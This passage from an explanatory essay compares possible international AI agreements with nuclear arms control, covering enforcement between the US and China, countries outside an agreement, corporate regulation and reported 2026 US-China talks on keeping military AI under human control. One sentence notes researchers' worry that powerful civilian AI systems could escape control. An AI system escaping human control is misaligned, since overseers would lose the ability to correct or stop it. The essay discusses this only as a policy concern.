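An AI agreement would be in most danger if the United States or China left it. Nobody could coerce either country the way the superpowers coerced their allies, so the main penalty for leaving would be that the other resumed its own AI programme. The superpowers enforced their arms treaties in much the same way. China would also remember that the United States left the INF Treaty and the nuclear agreement with Iran.

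Scher and colleagues think that even if both parties stayed in the agreement, the next-closest developer would probably catch up with today's frontier within a couple of years unless the two parties enforced the limits worldwide. Under the proposal, they would offer other countries security and access to computing for permitted uses, and threaten those that refused with sanctions and visa bans.

North Korea is an unlikely candidate. Its hackers might steal a model's weights, but it would struggle to buy and power enough chips to train a better one. Russia is a more likely candidate, because it is already under heavy sanctions, has nuclear weapons and can veto Security Council resolutions. But in 2024 McNamara described Russia's AI industry as weakened by sanctions and the departure of skilled workers, and thought Russia would probably turn to China for technology. China would then have to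 choose, as it did with North Korea, between enforcing the rules and supporting a partner.

The United States could also end up sheltering a country that broke the rules. A rich partner with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, would depend on American chips and protection, so Washington could pressure it, as it did South Korea in the 1970s. But if Washington badly needed the country's help with something else, it might ignore the violation, as it did with Pakistan. Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he keeps to that, fewer countries will be able to try breaking the rules.

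A country that stayed out of an AI agreement would have one large disadvantage that North Korea did not, because it could not easily learn to make advanced chips and the countries that make them could all be members. But open-weight models would give it a good start. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. An agreement would have to restrict the publication of the most capable models, or its own members would be supplying the countries that stayed out.

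### Companies, and a danger nobody has defined

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, but private companies develop most frontier AI. McNamara observes that the American armed forces now rely heavily on civilian technology, and that Washington is reluctant to impose strict safety rules that could make it lose the lead. The experts who advise on those rules often have a commercial interest in AI, unlike nuclear scientists on government programmes.

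Companies may nevertheless be easier to restrain than states. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that governments often break treaties, whereas companies have to obey the law, and even a country with no leading AI developer can fine a multinational billions of dollars. A government would also find it easier to let foreign inspectors into a company than into its army. American companies might challenge the rules in court, since restrictions on software can raise free speech problems under the US constitution. The larger risk is that governments will take over more of the work as its military value becomes clearer, which would soon make an agreement covering only companies out of date.

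It would also be hard to define what the companies must not do. Asterisk explains that the IAEA can do its job because people agree on what a nuclear accident is and which activities could lead to a bomb. There is no such agreement about AI. Separating military from civilian work would not solve this, because many researchers worry just as much about powerful civilian systems escaping control. Hiroshima also showed every government what to fear from the bomb, and AI has caused no disaster on that scale.

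Waiting to act could be a mistake. North Korea was much harder to restrain once it had a bomb, and a government that already had a dangerous model could keep copies whatever it promised. But if governments act too early, they may restrict the wrong things. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's risks only once it has become hard to control.

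The nuclear regime developed slowly. The NPT came into force 25 years after the first bomb, and its inspectors did not get their stronger protocol until 1997. Asterisk argues from this that weak early rules are no reason to despair, since governments can strengthen them after a warning. That is a reasonable argument for starting with small steps, such as registering chips, as long as governments agree in advance what would make them go further, because AI is moving too fast for them to take another thirty years.

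### What governments agreed in 2026

Pressure for a slower pace grew in the United States during 2026. The AI company employees wrote to the government in July, and politicians and at least one senior executive later added to the pressure. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who had helped propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The White House accord that leading American AI companies signed in September is voluntary, so it gives China little assurance.

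American and Chinese officials held talks on AI that same month. Roytburg calls them the first, although officials from the two countries had met in Geneva in May 2024. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two leaders still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

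On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments aimed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The alert channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before SALT I. Neither side has to give up any capability to use it. Sharing test methods may be harder. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation, summarised by Hatz, found that governments need a lot of trust to share complex safety technology, because explaining it can expose sensitive information.

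Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so this extends the principle to other major military operations.

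VOA found no mention of the new understanding in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A human could also be involved in a decision without really making it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

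The understanding covers how armies use AI and does not limit its development. The "joint guardrails" Trump announced on 20 November might limit development, but NPR reported that nobody had given any details or a date for negotiating them. In Shenzhen, Trump had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

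Washington had also tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
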